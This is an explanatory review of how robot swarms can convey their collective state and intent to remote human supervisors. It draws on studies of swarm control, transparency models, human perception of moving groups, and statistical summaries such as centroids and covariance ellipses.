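# Conveying the collective state and intent of robot swarms to human supervisors

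## What is a robot swarm, and what does its supervisor need to know?

A robot swarm is a large group of robots that coordinate through local rules, without a central plan. Each robot senses its surroundings and the robots near it, and adjusts its motion in response. No single robot has information about what the whole group is doing. The pattern a person sees from above, such as a flock crossing a field or a crowd closing in on one spot, arises from many of these small adjustments, and engineers call it emergent behavior. The idea comes from fish schools, bird flocks and bee colonies. Swarm robotics has since become an engineering field, with proposed uses in search and rescue, environmental monitoring, space exploration and defense.

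*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), the first survey of how people work with swarms, distinguishes them from other multi-robot systems by whether individual robots have explicit goals. In an ordinary multi-robot team, each robot has such goals, makes and carries out plans, and can take a different role from the others. If three rescue robots are each assigned a building, for example, a supervisor can query the second robot and see that it plans to search the school now and the clinic next. A swarm has no such plan to read, and one of its robots could probably do nothing useful alone. The supervisor usually can't pick out a single robot and give it an order either, according to *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, 2017). But a swarm tolerates losses and grows easily, because the remaining robots keep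 following the same rules when some fail, and nobody has to rewrite a plan when more arrive.

Published work does not always use the term "swarm" this strictly. Walker complained that much of the research on "swarms" used a centralized planner or could not scale to larger numbers. Nine years later, Barca (2026), in *A review of human swarm interaction*, raised the same objection to a virtual-reality interface whose robots all connected to one control center. The distinction matters when judging a display because a central computer already holds the state of the whole group, while a true swarm has to gather it from many robots over whatever links it has.

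### Three rules and three behaviors

Most swarms in this literature follow some mix of three rules. Robots move away from each other when they come too close, align with the heading of their neighbors, and move toward each other so that the group does not scatter. Craig Reynolds wrote a version of these rules to animate flocks of birds in computer graphics. The biologist Iain Couzin and his colleagues later modeled animal groups with three zones around each individual, which *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) describes as zones of repulsion, orientation and attraction.

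Walker's simulator shows how the rules become motion. Sixty times a second, each robot computes an arrow, or vector, for every rule in force, multiplies each by a weight, and adds them up:

goal = w₁ × repel + w₂ × align + w₃ × attract

The robot then turns toward the goal vector and moves forward, within fixed limits on speed and turning rate. The group's behavior depends on which terms are switched on and the distance over which each one acts.

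| Behavior | Repel | Align | Attract | What the group does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendezvous | At close range only | Off | Toward the center of a box drawn around the neighbors | Gathers in one place |
| Flocking | Out to middle range | On | Toward the neighbors' average position | Travels together in one direction |
| Dispersion | Out to full sensing range | Off | Off | Spreads out until neighbors are about one sensing range apart |

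The rows differ only slightly, and none contains a reference to the group. A rendezvousing robot keeps moving toward the middle of whichever neighbors it can sense. Because all the robots do this, a meeting point emerges that none of them had in memory.

A swarm can behave in different ways under the same rules. Couzin's model, with one fixed set of rules, produces four patterns: a disordered cloud, a rotating ring, a loose flock with a common heading, and a tight parallel school. The pattern depends on the sizes of the zones and on where the individuals start. A supervisor who knows the program on every robot could therefore still have to look at the group to find out what it is doing.

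### Two hundred drones over a damaged town

Suppose an earthquake has damaged a town and a rescue service sends 200 small drones to search it. One supervisor oversees them from a control room several kilometers away. The drones flock from their launch site to the worst-hit district, disperse over it to look for survivors, and rendezvous when it is time to leave.

In a simulation, Roundtree and colleagues gave one operator four groups of 200 drones, and each group searched about two square kilometers of city. Barca found that researchers still test most interfaces in simulation or with a small number of robots. Exceptions include field trials with 100 robots and a system in which one person supervised 174 ground and air vehicles.

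A supervisor far from the drones will often see only a partial picture of the swarm, already some seconds old. Walker calculated the traffic for a swarm of the same size, 200 robots. If every robot reports two coordinates, a heading and a speed, at 16 bits each, one update of the whole swarm takes 12,800 bits. A good connection can carry that easily, but several updates a second can overload a poor one, and 200 separate connections to one base station would crowd the radio frequencies and deliver messages out of order.

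Kolling and colleagues give three reasons for a person to supervise a swarm that coordinates itself. The person can notice and make up for failings of the autonomy, may have information that the robots cannot sense, and can pass on a change in the goals of the mission. In the town, for example, the drones might keep inspecting a smoking chimney, a caller might report that everyone got out of the school, or the rescue service might want half of the drones over a cracked dam. Barca adds that someone has to take responsibility for decisions when the swarm undertakes high-risk tasks. Kolling's slide primer *Human-Swarm Interaction* also lists debugging as one of the person's jobs.

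A human supervisor may not improve a swarm's results. In an experiment by Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, also titled *Human-Swarm Interaction*, 32 participants guided a simulated swarm that collected information from targets appearing at random on a map. The robots had to stay linked to one another to relay what they found. The five maps ranged from an open field to a cluttered building plan. On open ground, a simple autonomous program written for that one mission scored higher than the participants did. On the complicated maps, where the standard behaviors lose their performance guarantees, the operators adapted. This is one simulated task, but it suggests that a supervisor is useful mainly where the designers' assumptions fail, as they may in a town full of rubble.

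### What the supervisor can do

Kolling and colleagues sort the ways of influencing a swarm into four kinds, and Barca's review, a decade on, still uses the same four.

The simplest way to control a swarm is to choose a behavior for it. The supervisor sends a command such as "disperse", and the robots carry it out by following their local rules, so the command needs very little bandwidth. The supervisor needs to recognize each behavior on sight and judge when to switch.

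A supervisor can also change the parameters of the rules, such as the range at which drones repel each other, which can be extended to spread out the search pattern. The effect is indirect because a parameter changes how pairs of robots interact, and the group pattern results from those interactions. Designers mostly set parameters before deployment, and when Kolling and colleagues surveyed the field, they found hardly any user studies of people adjusting them during a mission.

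The supervisor can place cues in the environment, such as a virtual beacon over the hospital. Any drone that comes near the beacon responds to it while the beacon is there. Virtual pheromones, modeled on the scent trails of ants, work the same way but fade with time. In one simulation, operators used them to control as many as 50,000 drones. But in the experiment with the 32 participants, untrained people did worse with beacons than when they selected a set of robots and gave it a behavior directly.

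Finally, the supervisor can steer a few robots as leaders and let the others follow. In Walker's flocking algorithm, the leaders take their heading from the operator, robots in range of a leader copy the closest one, and the rest average their neighbors' headings, so the command spreads outward. Experiments reviewed by Kolling and colleagues found that operators have better control when the other robots can identify the leaders. When the leaders are indistinguishable from the other robots and only bias the average, control is weaker overall but more robust to heavy sensing error. Barca notes that steering leaders by hand takes considerable effort from the operator, and that an adversary can cripple the swarm by disabling the leaders.

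Each of these methods acts through the local rules before its effect appears in the group. After giving a command, the drones' supervisor has to wait and work out from the display whether the swarm is responding, still settling, or going wrong.

### How many robots one person can handle

Fan-out is the standard measure in human-robot interaction research of how many robots one person can operate at once. It depends on neglect tolerance, which is how long a person can leave a robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* uses this neglect time to measure how autonomous a robot is. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* explains that fan-out rises when robots tolerate more neglect and when each interaction takes less time. If each robot can work alone for 90 seconds and needs 10 seconds of attention per visit,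 one operator can attend to nine others before the first needs help again, which gives a fan-out of ten.

The sum assumes that the robots do not depend on one another. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues state this condition in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments*, where they use neglect tolerance to predict how well a team will perform. Visiting each of the 200 drones in turn is impractical, because at 10 seconds per drone, one round takes more than half an hour.

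A swarm avoids this because one command can serve every robot. Kolling and colleagues describe the difference using computer scientists' notation for the complexity of algorithms. When n independent robots each need attention, the operator's effort grows in proportion to n, written O(n). When the robots must work together and the operator has to coordinate them, as when several robots push one box, effort grows faster than n. When the robots coordinate themselves and the operator commands them as one, effort stays constant, written O(1), whether there are 20 drones or 200.

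Effort no longer stays constant if the supervisor splits the drones into, say, five groups with separate tasks. Kolling's primer treats each group as if it were one robot in an ordinary team, so effort grows with the number of groups. Neglect tolerance also fits swarms badly, because it assumes that a robot does worse the longer a person ignores it. A swarm can do better if the operator waits for it to settle, a property called neglect benevolence. O(1) also describes only the effort of giving commands. Kolling and colleagues caution that the overall difficulty depends on the rest of the loop too, including how well the operator can make out the state of the swarm. An operator can tell a swarm of any size to disperse with one click, but judging whether this is the right moment may take much more effort.

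### What the supervisor needs to know

Human-factors researchers call this kind of knowledge situation awareness. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) gives the usual account, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. For the supervisor of the drones, level 1 might be seeing that most of the swarm is over the eastern quarter and that 40 drones have not reported for a minute. Level 2 is realizing that the swarm has split in two, with the smaller part out of contact across the river. Level 3 is expecting that part to drift farther off and leave the hospital district unsearched. Each level builds on the one below. Endsley identifies attention and working memory as critical limits on the whole process, and following 200 moving dots demands a lot of both.

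Projection is the level a supervisor needs most. Kolling and colleagues hold that an operator must be able to predict the swarm's future state reasonably accurately, because otherwise the operator cannot relate a command to its effect. The accuracy required depends on the task.

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, turned Endsley's levels of a person's situation awareness into requirements for the interface. Its SAT model defines transparency as the quality of an interface that lets an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. At level 1 the interface shows the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. At level 2 it shows the reasoning and constraints behind those actions, and at level 3 the projected outcome, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty in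 the projection. Unlike Endsley's levels, these do not build on one another, so an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which updates the model, repeats that the levels are independent in this way. Chen and colleagues also warn against expecting transparency to raise trust, because a good display should make people trust an unreliable agent less. They had in mind an agent that has its own goals and reasons about how to reach them, and one of their worked examples is a single robot in an infantry squad.

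## Why does transparency designed for a single agent break down for a swarm?

Chen and colleagues built the SAT model partly on a framework for software agents that have beliefs, desires and intentions. Such an agent stores a picture of the world, a goal, and a plan for reaching it, all of which an interface can display. Steane, Oakes and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, reviewed 55 papers and found that most ground control stations for drones also serve one machine at a time, through instruments like those in a cockpit. They found very little guidance on designing for swarms.

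For a single search drone with its own planner, the display could show that the drone is over the school, that it will go to the clinic next because it doesn't have enough battery to reach the dam, and that it should get to the clinic in four minutes. A swarm has no such record of its own state, reasoning and predictions, and each SAT level fails for a different reason.

### Level 1: the reports do not add up to a group state

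A poor link will deliver only some of the drones' reports, and the missing ones are unlikely to be a random sample, because drones that drift out of range together stop reporting at the same time. A display that draws only the drones still reporting can therefore show a compact swarm when the swarm has split.

Even a complete set of reports has to be interpreted. Suppose the river separates 120 drones from another 80, one kilometer away. The swarm's average position is then 400 meters from the larger group, where there may be no drone. The average heading can mislead as well, because individual headings cancel out both when the drones circle in a ring and when they form a disordered cloud. To tell the two apart, someone has to compare each drone's heading with its position relative to the swarm's center, and no single report contains that comparison.

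Goals and proposed actions, which also belong to level 1, are even less helpful. At the update rate of Walker's simulator, 200 drones would produce 12,000 proposed actions a second. Most would be slight turns, and none would describe a collective action such as searching the eastern quarter.

### Level 2: the reason for each move does not explain the group's move

Suppose the drones turn away from the hospital and the supervisor wants to know why, which level 2 should explain. Any one drone turned because its neighbors did, and they turned because their own neighbors did. This chain of reasons may lead back to the drone where it began. Every step is correct, but the supervisor still doesn't know why the group turned away from the hospital.

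A simulation in *Human-Swarm Interactions Based on Managing Attractors* (Brown, Kerman and Goodrich, 2014) shows that a longer record of the chain would not solve this. Brown and colleagues gave 100 agents identical rules and settings and started them at random positions and headings inside a square 20 units wide. The agents settled into either a flock or a rotating ring. Researchers call such stable patterns attractors because the group moves toward them from many different starting points. The team varied the distance within which agents align with one another and ran 100 trials of 200 seconds at each value. At a distance of 8 units, flocks and rings formed about equally often.

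The agents followed the same rules whichever pattern formed. *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, describes a common kind of explanation, which compares what happened with a case where it did not happen and looks for the factor that differs. In this simulation, the factors that differ are where the agents started and which neighbors each one happened to sense. Sensing is random in the model, and an agent 10 units away is visible only one time in ten. A full account of why a ring formed would list thousands of chance sightings, and no supervisor could use it. A usable explanation has to describe the group, for example "the swarm lost contact with its leaders at the river".

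The simulation involved no human participants and no real robots, so it leaves open how well a person would cope with such a swarm.

### Level 3: no robot stores a forecast

For the projection at level 3, a robot with a planner can supply the route and arrival time it has already computed. A drone in the swarm computes only its next turn, so combining the computations of 200 drones gives a forecast of a fraction of a second. A longer forecast requires a computer outside the swarm to simulate the whole group from the last reported positions, so any gaps at level 1 carry over into level 3.

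Knowing a swarm's rules and their current settings isn't enough to predict its behavior either. Brown and colleagues also raised the alignment distance in steps and then lowered it. Between about 4 and 12 units, the pattern depended on what the swarm had been doing earlier. Once the agents had formed a flock, lowering the distance did not bring back the ring. They kept flocking until the distance reached zero, when they circled in both directions. A supervisor who raised this setting by mistake could therefore restore the old value and still have a flock instead of a ring.

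But the same persistence makes a settled swarm easy to predict. A stable flock will probably remain a flock, so the supervisor can leave it alone for a while. Forecasting is hardest before the swarm settles. If it is equally likely to form a flock or a ring, the display has to show both possibilities, because showing only one would be wrong half the time.

### Four meanings of a swarm's "intent"

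A robot's plan defines its intent, but a swarm's "intent" can mean what the operator wants, what the designer wanted, the pattern that the rules are driving the swarm toward, or the option that is gaining support inside it. Published work uses the word in more than one of these senses. Chen and colleagues mean the agent's own intent, but they also take from earlier research on trust the idea that people should use automation as its designer intended. Steane and colleagues cite a condition for meaningful human control under which a system adjusts its behavior to the intent of its operators or its designers.

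The four can all differ at once. Suppose the drones have to choose a new base. The supervisor has heard that people are trapped near the hospital and wants the base there. The designers programmed the drones to find the site with the best landing surface and radio reception, which is the school roof. Scouts inspect the sites, return, and recruit other drones. The swarm commits to a site once 30% of the drones support it, which is the quorum Roundtree and colleagues used in their simulation. The market square is closest, so its scouts return sooner and recruit more often, and it now has 50 supporters to the school's 20. Meanwhile, the drones waiting in the air are settling into a ring over the launch site.

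| Meaning of "intent" | Where it resides | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's goal | In the supervisor's mind, and partly in the commands sent | A base at the hospital |
| The designer's goal | In the specification of the software | The best site in range, which is the school |
| The pattern the rules drive toward | In no one place; it follows from the rules, positions and headings | A ring over the launch site |
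| The option gaining support | Spread across the drones, one preference in each | The market square |

A display with a single field marked "intent" could accurately show any of these. "Selecting the best site" describes the program correctly but gives the supervisor no reason to act. "Market square: 50 of the 60 drones needed" shows that the swarm is ten drones away from a choice that neither the supervisor nor the designers wanted. The pattern and the option make up the swarm's collective intent, meaning what it will settle on if nobody intervenes. Designers can write the other two into a display in advance, but the pattern and the option have to be measured from the swarm.

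Experiments have found a bias similar to the one toward a convenient site in this example. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) reports a comparison of two decision models for simulated swarms. One judged sites by their value alone, and the other also corrected for bias from the environment. Without a human operator, the corrected model was slower but 57% more accurate on hard decisions. The designers of both models wanted the swarm to find the best site, so a supervisor could not have inferred from that goal which site was winning.

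The operator's goal and the swarm's pattern can also conflict. Brown and colleagues simulated an idealized operator trying to turn a flock into a ring by sending a constant command to between 10 and 100 of the 100 agents. Success depended on how many agents received the command and how much weight they gave it relative to their neighbors' influence. If too few agents respond, a display of the commanded behavior will show a ring while the swarm is still a flock.

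### Which parts of transparency carry over

Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams (2019), in *Transparency*, examined which requirements from other human-machine systems could apply to swarms. They mapped the relationships among factors that affect transparency or that transparency affects, and Roundtree's later experiments use part of this map. Explainability, usability and performance have the most connections of the factors linked directly to transparency. Designers can build explainability and usability into a display, then test the display by measuring how well the person and the swarm perform together. The number of connections shows how central a factor is on the map, but doesn't measure how much difference that factor makes to a supervisor.

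In those experiments, Roundtree and colleagues also use a broader definition of transparency than the SAT model does, adding roles and interactions to what a person should understand. When a base must be chosen, for example, the supervisor needs to know whether the swarm will decide by itself or is only gathering information for a human decision.

Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams objected that earlier research on swarm transparency had assumed perfect communication. They expect communication in real systems to be imperfect because bandwidth is limited, emergent behavior changes with the environment, and a person can process only so much information from so many robots. A better radio would address only the bandwidth limit. It could even increase the supervisor's workload, since Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise with the amount of information displayed.

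Imperfect communication also makes the "current state" at level 1 an estimate pieced together from reports of different ages. The SAT model places information about uncertainty at level 3, with the projection, but a swarm's supervisor already needs it at level 1. A line such as "160 of 200 drones heard from in the last ten seconds" would help the supervisor judge how far to trust the estimate.

In *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*, Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers use the term "transparency" widely but define it poorly. They make it the overarching concept, with interpretability, explainability and predictability as its parts. In their architecture, transparency contributes to situation awareness, which makes trustworthy teaming between people and swarms possible.

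Separating the parts of transparency is useful because a swarm can have one without another. The ring in Brown's simulation is predictable once it has formed, but it is hard to explain why the agents formed a ring rather than a flock. Before the agents settle, someone who can state all the rules still may not know which pattern will appear. Adding explanations to a display therefore may not make the swarm easier to predict.

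Woodgate and colleagues use the terms differently. For them, transparency concerns the availability of information, and interpretability is how well an observer can understand it. They define interpretability by whether an observation reduces the observer's uncertainty or improves the observer's predictions. By their definition, a screen that accurately shows 200 drones as dots makes the drones' positions transparent, even if it doesn't help the supervisor predict what the swarm will do. By Chen and colleagues' definition, the same screen doesn't achieve transparency, because the supervisor still doesn't comprehend what the system is doing.

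### Swarms that do have a plan

The argument so far applies to swarms in the strict sense. Many systems called swarms run plays, prepared sequences of tasks that a central station assigns to the vehicles. *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026) defines a swarm as three or more unmanned vehicles under unified command. In the design it favors, a command node collects information from all the vehicles, assigns the tasks, and sends out the orders. The node holds the group's state, the constraints behind each assignment, and the plan. An interface built on the SAT model can therefore show something at every level, because the supervisor deals mainly with one agent, the planner.

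Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, of the German Aerospace Center, would largely avoid the transparency problem by not using decentralized swarms where failure could kill people. They rate centralized control high on predictability and ease of integrating a human operator, and decentralized control low on both. This is a serious argument, but the ratings are qualitative summaries of earlier studies. In their abstract, they also rank centralized control ahead on every metric, but in their table they rate decentralized control higher for fault tolerance and robust communication, even when the centralized system has backup command nodes and a mesh network.

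In the damaged town, if the link across the river fails, the drones on the far side have to continue under local rules, and the central plan may no longer describe what they are doing. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich list local autonomy among the safeguards for a centralized system. They also consider hybrid designs, in which a center makes mission-level decisions and the vehicles handle low-level behavior locally. They rate hybrid designs medium on predictability and low on human integration. In a hybrid swarm, the plan can explain why a group went to the dam, but it may not explain why the group is circling there instead of crossing.

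The breakdown is therefore mildest where one computer holds the plan and has good links to every vehicle, and worst in large decentralized swarms with unreliable links and rules that allow several stable patterns.

The severity of this problem also changes during a mission. Brown and colleagues argue that a person can treat a settled flock or ring as one unit and ignore the individual agents. In *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction*, Brown, Goodrich and colleagues (2016) propose that the collective state is what people fundamentally perceive in a swarm. A single-aircraft display, which shows one position and heading, may work well for a settled flock. But it is likely to fail after a new command or a split, while the drones are between patterns and the supervisor has to decide whether to step in.

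## What can people see in a moving swarm without help?

The simplest display of a swarm draws one dot for each robot and leaves the interpretation to the viewer. People are good at finding a pattern in moving dots, even when most of the dots are not part of it. They are worse at recognizing when there is no pattern, and they make systematic errors in judging where a group is and when it will arrive.

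### Seeing many dots as one group

A person can follow only about three to five moving objects at once, according to *Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms*, a trade-press summary of research for the US Army published by Mobility Engineering Technology. When there are more, people tend to see a group, and they can quickly estimate its average direction, size or position. The supervisor of the 200 drones can therefore see roughly which way the swarm is going, but can't follow each drone.

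People see a swarm as a group when its members move together. Dots that move the same way look like parts of one thing, an effect psychologists call common fate. In research that Walker cites, viewers could pick out dots with a common direction even when as many as 97% of the dots on the screen moved at random. Ten or twelve lights on a person's joints are also enough for a viewer to see someone walking.

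The members of a swarm move together, but no skeleton fixes the distances between them. In *Motion perception of biological swarms*, Seiffert, Hayes and colleagues (2015) tested whether people read a swarm's structure as well as they read a walking body. They used a recording of 256 schooling fish, with each fish drawn as a white dot. Sixteen participants memorized a short clip and then had to tell it from another clip, while randomly moving dots replaced some of the fish. The researchers also made a scrambled version by shifting each dot to a different place, which kept every fish's path but destroyed the school's arrangement. Participants reached 75% accuracy when only 7% of the dots still belonged to the school, but needed 18% in the scrambled version. They were therefore using the arrangement of the group as well as the individual paths.

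In a second experiment, four experienced observers, two of whom were authors or collaborators on the work, judged which way the dots were moving. They needed 12% of the dots to belong to the school, 14% to a loose spiral, and only 6% to a rigid rotating square. Seiffert and colleagues concluded that people see the overall flow of a swarm and have no special skill at reading its internal structure. They inferred that a display of the overall motion alone might serve a supervisor as well as a display of every robot. They did not test such a display, though Walker later did.

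People can see more in a moving group than its average order and cohesion, which are roughly how well its members line up and how closely they stay together. *A Turing test for collective motion* (2015) describes a computer model that statistically matched real fish schools on both measures. Members of the public who played an online game could still tell the real schools from the simulated ones. A display that showed only those two numbers instead of the moving dots would have left out whatever cues the players used.

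### Recognizing a behavior, or its absence

*Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016) examines how well people can name what a swarm is doing when many of its robots do something else. According to Walker's dissertation, which gives the full design, 72 participants recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk each watched 24 videos of 2,048 simulated robots. Rendezvous, flocking and dispersion appeared in six videos each, and in the other six every robot moved at random. Each video lasted 20 seconds, and participants could answer at any time.

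The first video of each behavior had half of the robots moving at random. After a correct answer, this share rose halfway to 100% for the next video of the same behavior, so someone who kept answering correctly saw 50%, 75%, 87.5% and so on. After a wrong answer, it fell halfway back toward 50%. The highest share at which participants still recognized a behavior averaged 85.38%, which left about 300 of the 2,048 robots carrying out the behavior.

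Rendezvous was significantly easier to recognize than flocking or dispersion, which Walker attributes to the robots visibly gathering at one point. Flocking was the only behavior for which longer viewing was clearly associated with better recognition, and viewing time accounted for about 16% of the variation in participants' scores. Participants chose how long to watch, so this correlation doesn't show that longer viewing helped. It plausibly did, because flocking robots need time to agree on a direction and show little common motion until they do. If the rescue drones look disordered a few seconds after a command to flock, they may still be agreeing on a direction.

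Many participants said they unfocused their eyes or looked at the picture as a whole. This works well for finding a faint pattern, but averaging over a group can also make a disorderly one look more unified than it is. That may explain why participants correctly identified videos with no organized behavior less often than videos of any of the three behaviors.

Walker reports that these differences were statistically significant, but not how often people got the random videos wrong. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because every behavior started at 50% noise, where participants always answered correctly, while the random videos had no easy version. And since 18 of the 24 videos contained a behavior, participants who were unsure had good reason to guess that one was there.

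A supervisor has a similar reason, because they have just commanded a behavior and expect to see it. Suppose the command to disperse never reaches the drones, and they drift over the launch site. Some will happen to move apart, and the supervisor may take this for the start of a dispersion. This error is worse than missing a real dispersion, because a supervisor who sees no pattern will probably keep looking, while one who sees the expected pattern has no reason to. A display should therefore show explicitly whether the robots are coordinating.

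*Assessing Human Judgment of Computationally Generated Swarming Behavior* (Harvey, Merrick and Abbass, 2018) reports a study in which 30 people watched 144 simulated groups of 100 particles and judged whether each moved like a swarm of living things. The study classed a group as swarming if its particles were clustered but did not all head the same way. Participants answered "swarming" for 73% of the groups that met this definition and 13% of those that did not. The figure was 9% when the particles followed no rules, but only three of the 144 groups were of that kind. The task was also easier than Walker's, in which people had to search for a faint behavior among hundreds of random robots. Together, the two studies suggest that people can tell a clear swarm from plain disorder, and that false recognition becomes a problem when they are looking for weak signs of a particular behavior.

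Harvey and colleagues also found that participants took 0.83 seconds on average to decide whether the particles were grouped and 1.76 seconds to decide whether they were moving in the same direction, excluding the time needed to press a button. Many leaned toward the screen when judging direction. People can see at a glance whether particles are close together, but they have to watch the movement over time to work out whether the particles share a heading, which fits Walker's finding about flocking.

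When the particles merged into one, two or three overlapping clumps, half or more of the participants did not call them grouped, apparently because they saw a few single particles. A tightly packed swarm on a zoomed-out map could likewise look like a handful of drones. Participants also recognized swarming more often at higher speed limits, from 61% of cases at the lowest to 84% at the highest, which was four times as fast. Zooming out slows the dots on the screen, so it may also make a swarm harder to recognize, although Harvey and colleagues did not test this.

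### Judging where the swarm is and where it will be

A supervisor who recognizes a flock may still misjudge when it will reach the river. In *Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion* (2019), people judged the center of a group of triangles standing in for robots. In still pictures, the group's apparent heading biased their answers. They placed the center too close to the point the triangles seemed to be heading for when that point lay inside the group, and too far from it when it lay outside. If all the drones face a river that they have not reached, the supervisor may therefore judge the swarm to be farther back than it is.

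Participants also predicted where the center of a moving group would be. They were more accurate, in both place and time, when all the triangles moved in lockstep than when the triangles followed a leader. They also did better with wavy paths than with parabolic ones.

Later work did not find the same advantage for lockstep. In *Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms* (Alzihabi, Elkin-Frankston and colleagues, 2023), people tracked a group of triangles until it disappeared from view, then clicked to show where and when they expected it to be. In the experiment as described by Mobility Engineering Technology, 24 participants each saw both lockstep and leader-driven groups on straight, arcing and wavy paths. The control scheme made very little difference. Participants underestimated time, and they placed the group less accurately when its path was complex. Their eyes followed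 arcs more closely than straight or wavy paths, but the eye-tracking and click measures of performance differed, so tracking a visible swarm well does not prove that someone can predict its motion well.

These results conflict, so they give little basis for choosing lockstep over leaders to help the supervisor. The timing error may matter more. A swarm that has stopped reporting is hidden much as the triangles were, and a supervisor who underestimates time will probably expect it to reappear too soon and may conclude that something has gone wrong. The experiments also used small groups with simple paths. Neither lockstep nor following a single leader reproduces the splits and pattern changes that local rules can cause, so prediction is likely to be harder with a real swarm.

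### Motion as a message

Designers can choose swarm motion that is easier for viewers to interpret. Robotics researchers call motion legible when an observer can infer the robot's goal from it. Capelli, Santos and Sabattini (2024), in *Toward the Legibility of Multi-robot Systems*, extended this definition to groups, so that an observer must be able to tell from the motion alone where the group is going and how the robots are arranging themselves relative to one another. In their virtual reality experiment, participants could tell whether the robots were gathering at a point, forming a shape or spreading out to cover an area. The setup imitates a person sharing a space with the robots. They considered the usual overhead view on a screen unsuitable for that purpose, but most remote supervisors have that view.

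Kim and Follmer (2021), in *Generating Legible and Glanceable Swarm Robot Motion*, used a view from above in online tests. They varied the robots' paths, collective behavior and density to draw attention to the goal. Collective behavior gave the most legible motion overall, and the best of these behaviors was rendezvous, which was also the easiest to recognize in Walker's experiment. But adjusting the paths worked best for what they call glanceability, which is how well people can predict the robots' intent before they pay focused attention. A supervisor who is watching closely may therefore need different motion from one who is busy with another screen.

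Legible motion of this kind requires the designer or the robots to have a goal already. It could make the drones' approach to the hospital easier to read once the supervisor has sent them there. It helps less while the swarm is still choosing between the school and the market square, because the drones have no agreed destination for their motion to reveal.

A swarm could also signal its condition by moving in set ways. In *Motion-based communication for robotic swarms in exploration missions*, Boucher, Stower and colleagues (2023) designed nine group motions for messages such as "low battery", "broken communication" and "operator intervention needed". In their simulation, 12 drones explore in a chain that keeps a link to the ground station. To send a message, drones leave the chain, form a shape and repeat a movement. In an online study with 98 participants, some motions conveyed their messages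 better than others. Boucher and colleagues intend the method for situations where lights, sound or other signals do not work. It could help a rescuer looking up at the drones. There is less reason to use it in a control room, since a link that can carry the drones' positions can usually carry a battery warning too, and drones are not searching while they perform a message.

Readable motion may not make people trust a swarm more. *Towards understanding the impact of swarm motion on human trust* reports 20 trials in which people used a robot swarm as an automated cloakroom. The robots moved either in a grid-like way or more organically, and performed equally well in both conditions. The type of motion changed how predictable the swarm seemed, but trust depended mainly on performance and reliability.

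*Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* (Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues, 2026) introduces the term "perceptual gap" for the difference between a swarm's physical organization and the organization an observer infers. This gap comes after the better-known reality gap, the difference between a swarm's behavior in simulation and on real robots. The project used three swarms in public performances: typically twelve 2-centimeter tabletop robots, four caged drones, and six human-sized wheeled robots with arms.

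Three behaviors ran from the same code on all three swarms, but they did not look the same. In one, Fireworks, the robots repeatedly spread out and drew together. A full cycle took 7.6 seconds on the large robots, 12.0 on the tabletop robots and 26.9 on the drones. The program counted control steps instead of seconds, and the drones' controller ran more slowly. Someone who had learned to recognize Fireworks on the large robots would have seen it at less than a third of that speed on the drones.

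Two common measures of swarm motion, shared heading and rotation around the center, also failed to detect this behavior. Both stayed within the range expected by chance during Fireworks. Imran and colleagues took the angle α between each robot's heading and the direction straight out from the group's center, then averaged cos 2α over the robots. The result is near +1 when robots move in and out, and near −1 when they circle. Doubling the angle makes inward and outward motion count the same. This index was higher than expected by chance in eight of nine recordings of Fireworks.

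After three of the performances, 54 audience members (13, 12 and 29) rated each swarm on 11 statements. The odds of a higher rating for meaningful movement were about four times as high for the tabletop robots as for the drones or the large robots. People compared the tabletop robots to ants, cells and schools of fish, and often described them as cooperating. They saw the drones as anything from jellyfish to military machines, and the large robots as dancers or swans but also as a threat, so people could find meaning in a swarm's motion without feeling at ease with it.

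These ratings do not show which swarm people understood best, because the questionnaire did not test whether viewers had correctly identified what a swarm was doing. A viewer can find a movement meaningful and still misread it. The swarms also differed in size, sound, costume and staging, and the tabletop robots performed twelve behaviors, while the other two swarms shared only three of them. Measuring the perceptual gap would require showing viewers the same behavior on different robots under the same conditions, and scoring their answers against what the group was doing, as Walker did with his simulated robots.

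## How can the state of a whole swarm be described in a few numbers?

Biologists who study fish schools and bird flocks summarize a group in a few numbers computed from its members' positions and headings. The measures of shared heading and rotation that did not detect Fireworks are two of these. A supervisor's display can use the same numbers, but each can be the same in situations that the supervisor needs to tell apart.

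### Position and spread

The centroid c is the average position of the N robots. If robot i is at position xᵢ, and Σ means a sum over all the robots, then:

c = (1/N) Σ xᵢ

An ellipse around the centroid can describe the spread. Its axes come from the covariance matrix, which records how much the positions vary in each direction:

S = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − c)(xᵢ − c)ᵀ

The eigenvectors of S give the directions of the two axes, and the square roots of its eigenvalues give the standard deviation of the positions along each. If four drones hover at the corners of a rectangle 600 meters long and 200 meters wide, the standard deviations are 300 and 100 meters. An ellipse with those half-lengths would leave all four drones outside, so a bounding ellipse, which has to contain every robot, would need to be about 1.4 times as long and as wide.

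An ellipse can describe a swarm in the plane with five numbers: two for its centroid, one for its angle, and two for the lengths of its axes. Belta and Kumar (2004), in *Abstraction and Control for Groups of Robots*, proposed controlling a group through such a description because it takes the same number of values however many robots there are. According to their *Controlling three dimensional swarms of robots*, the description takes nine numbers in three dimensions, and these numbers stay the same if two robots swap places.

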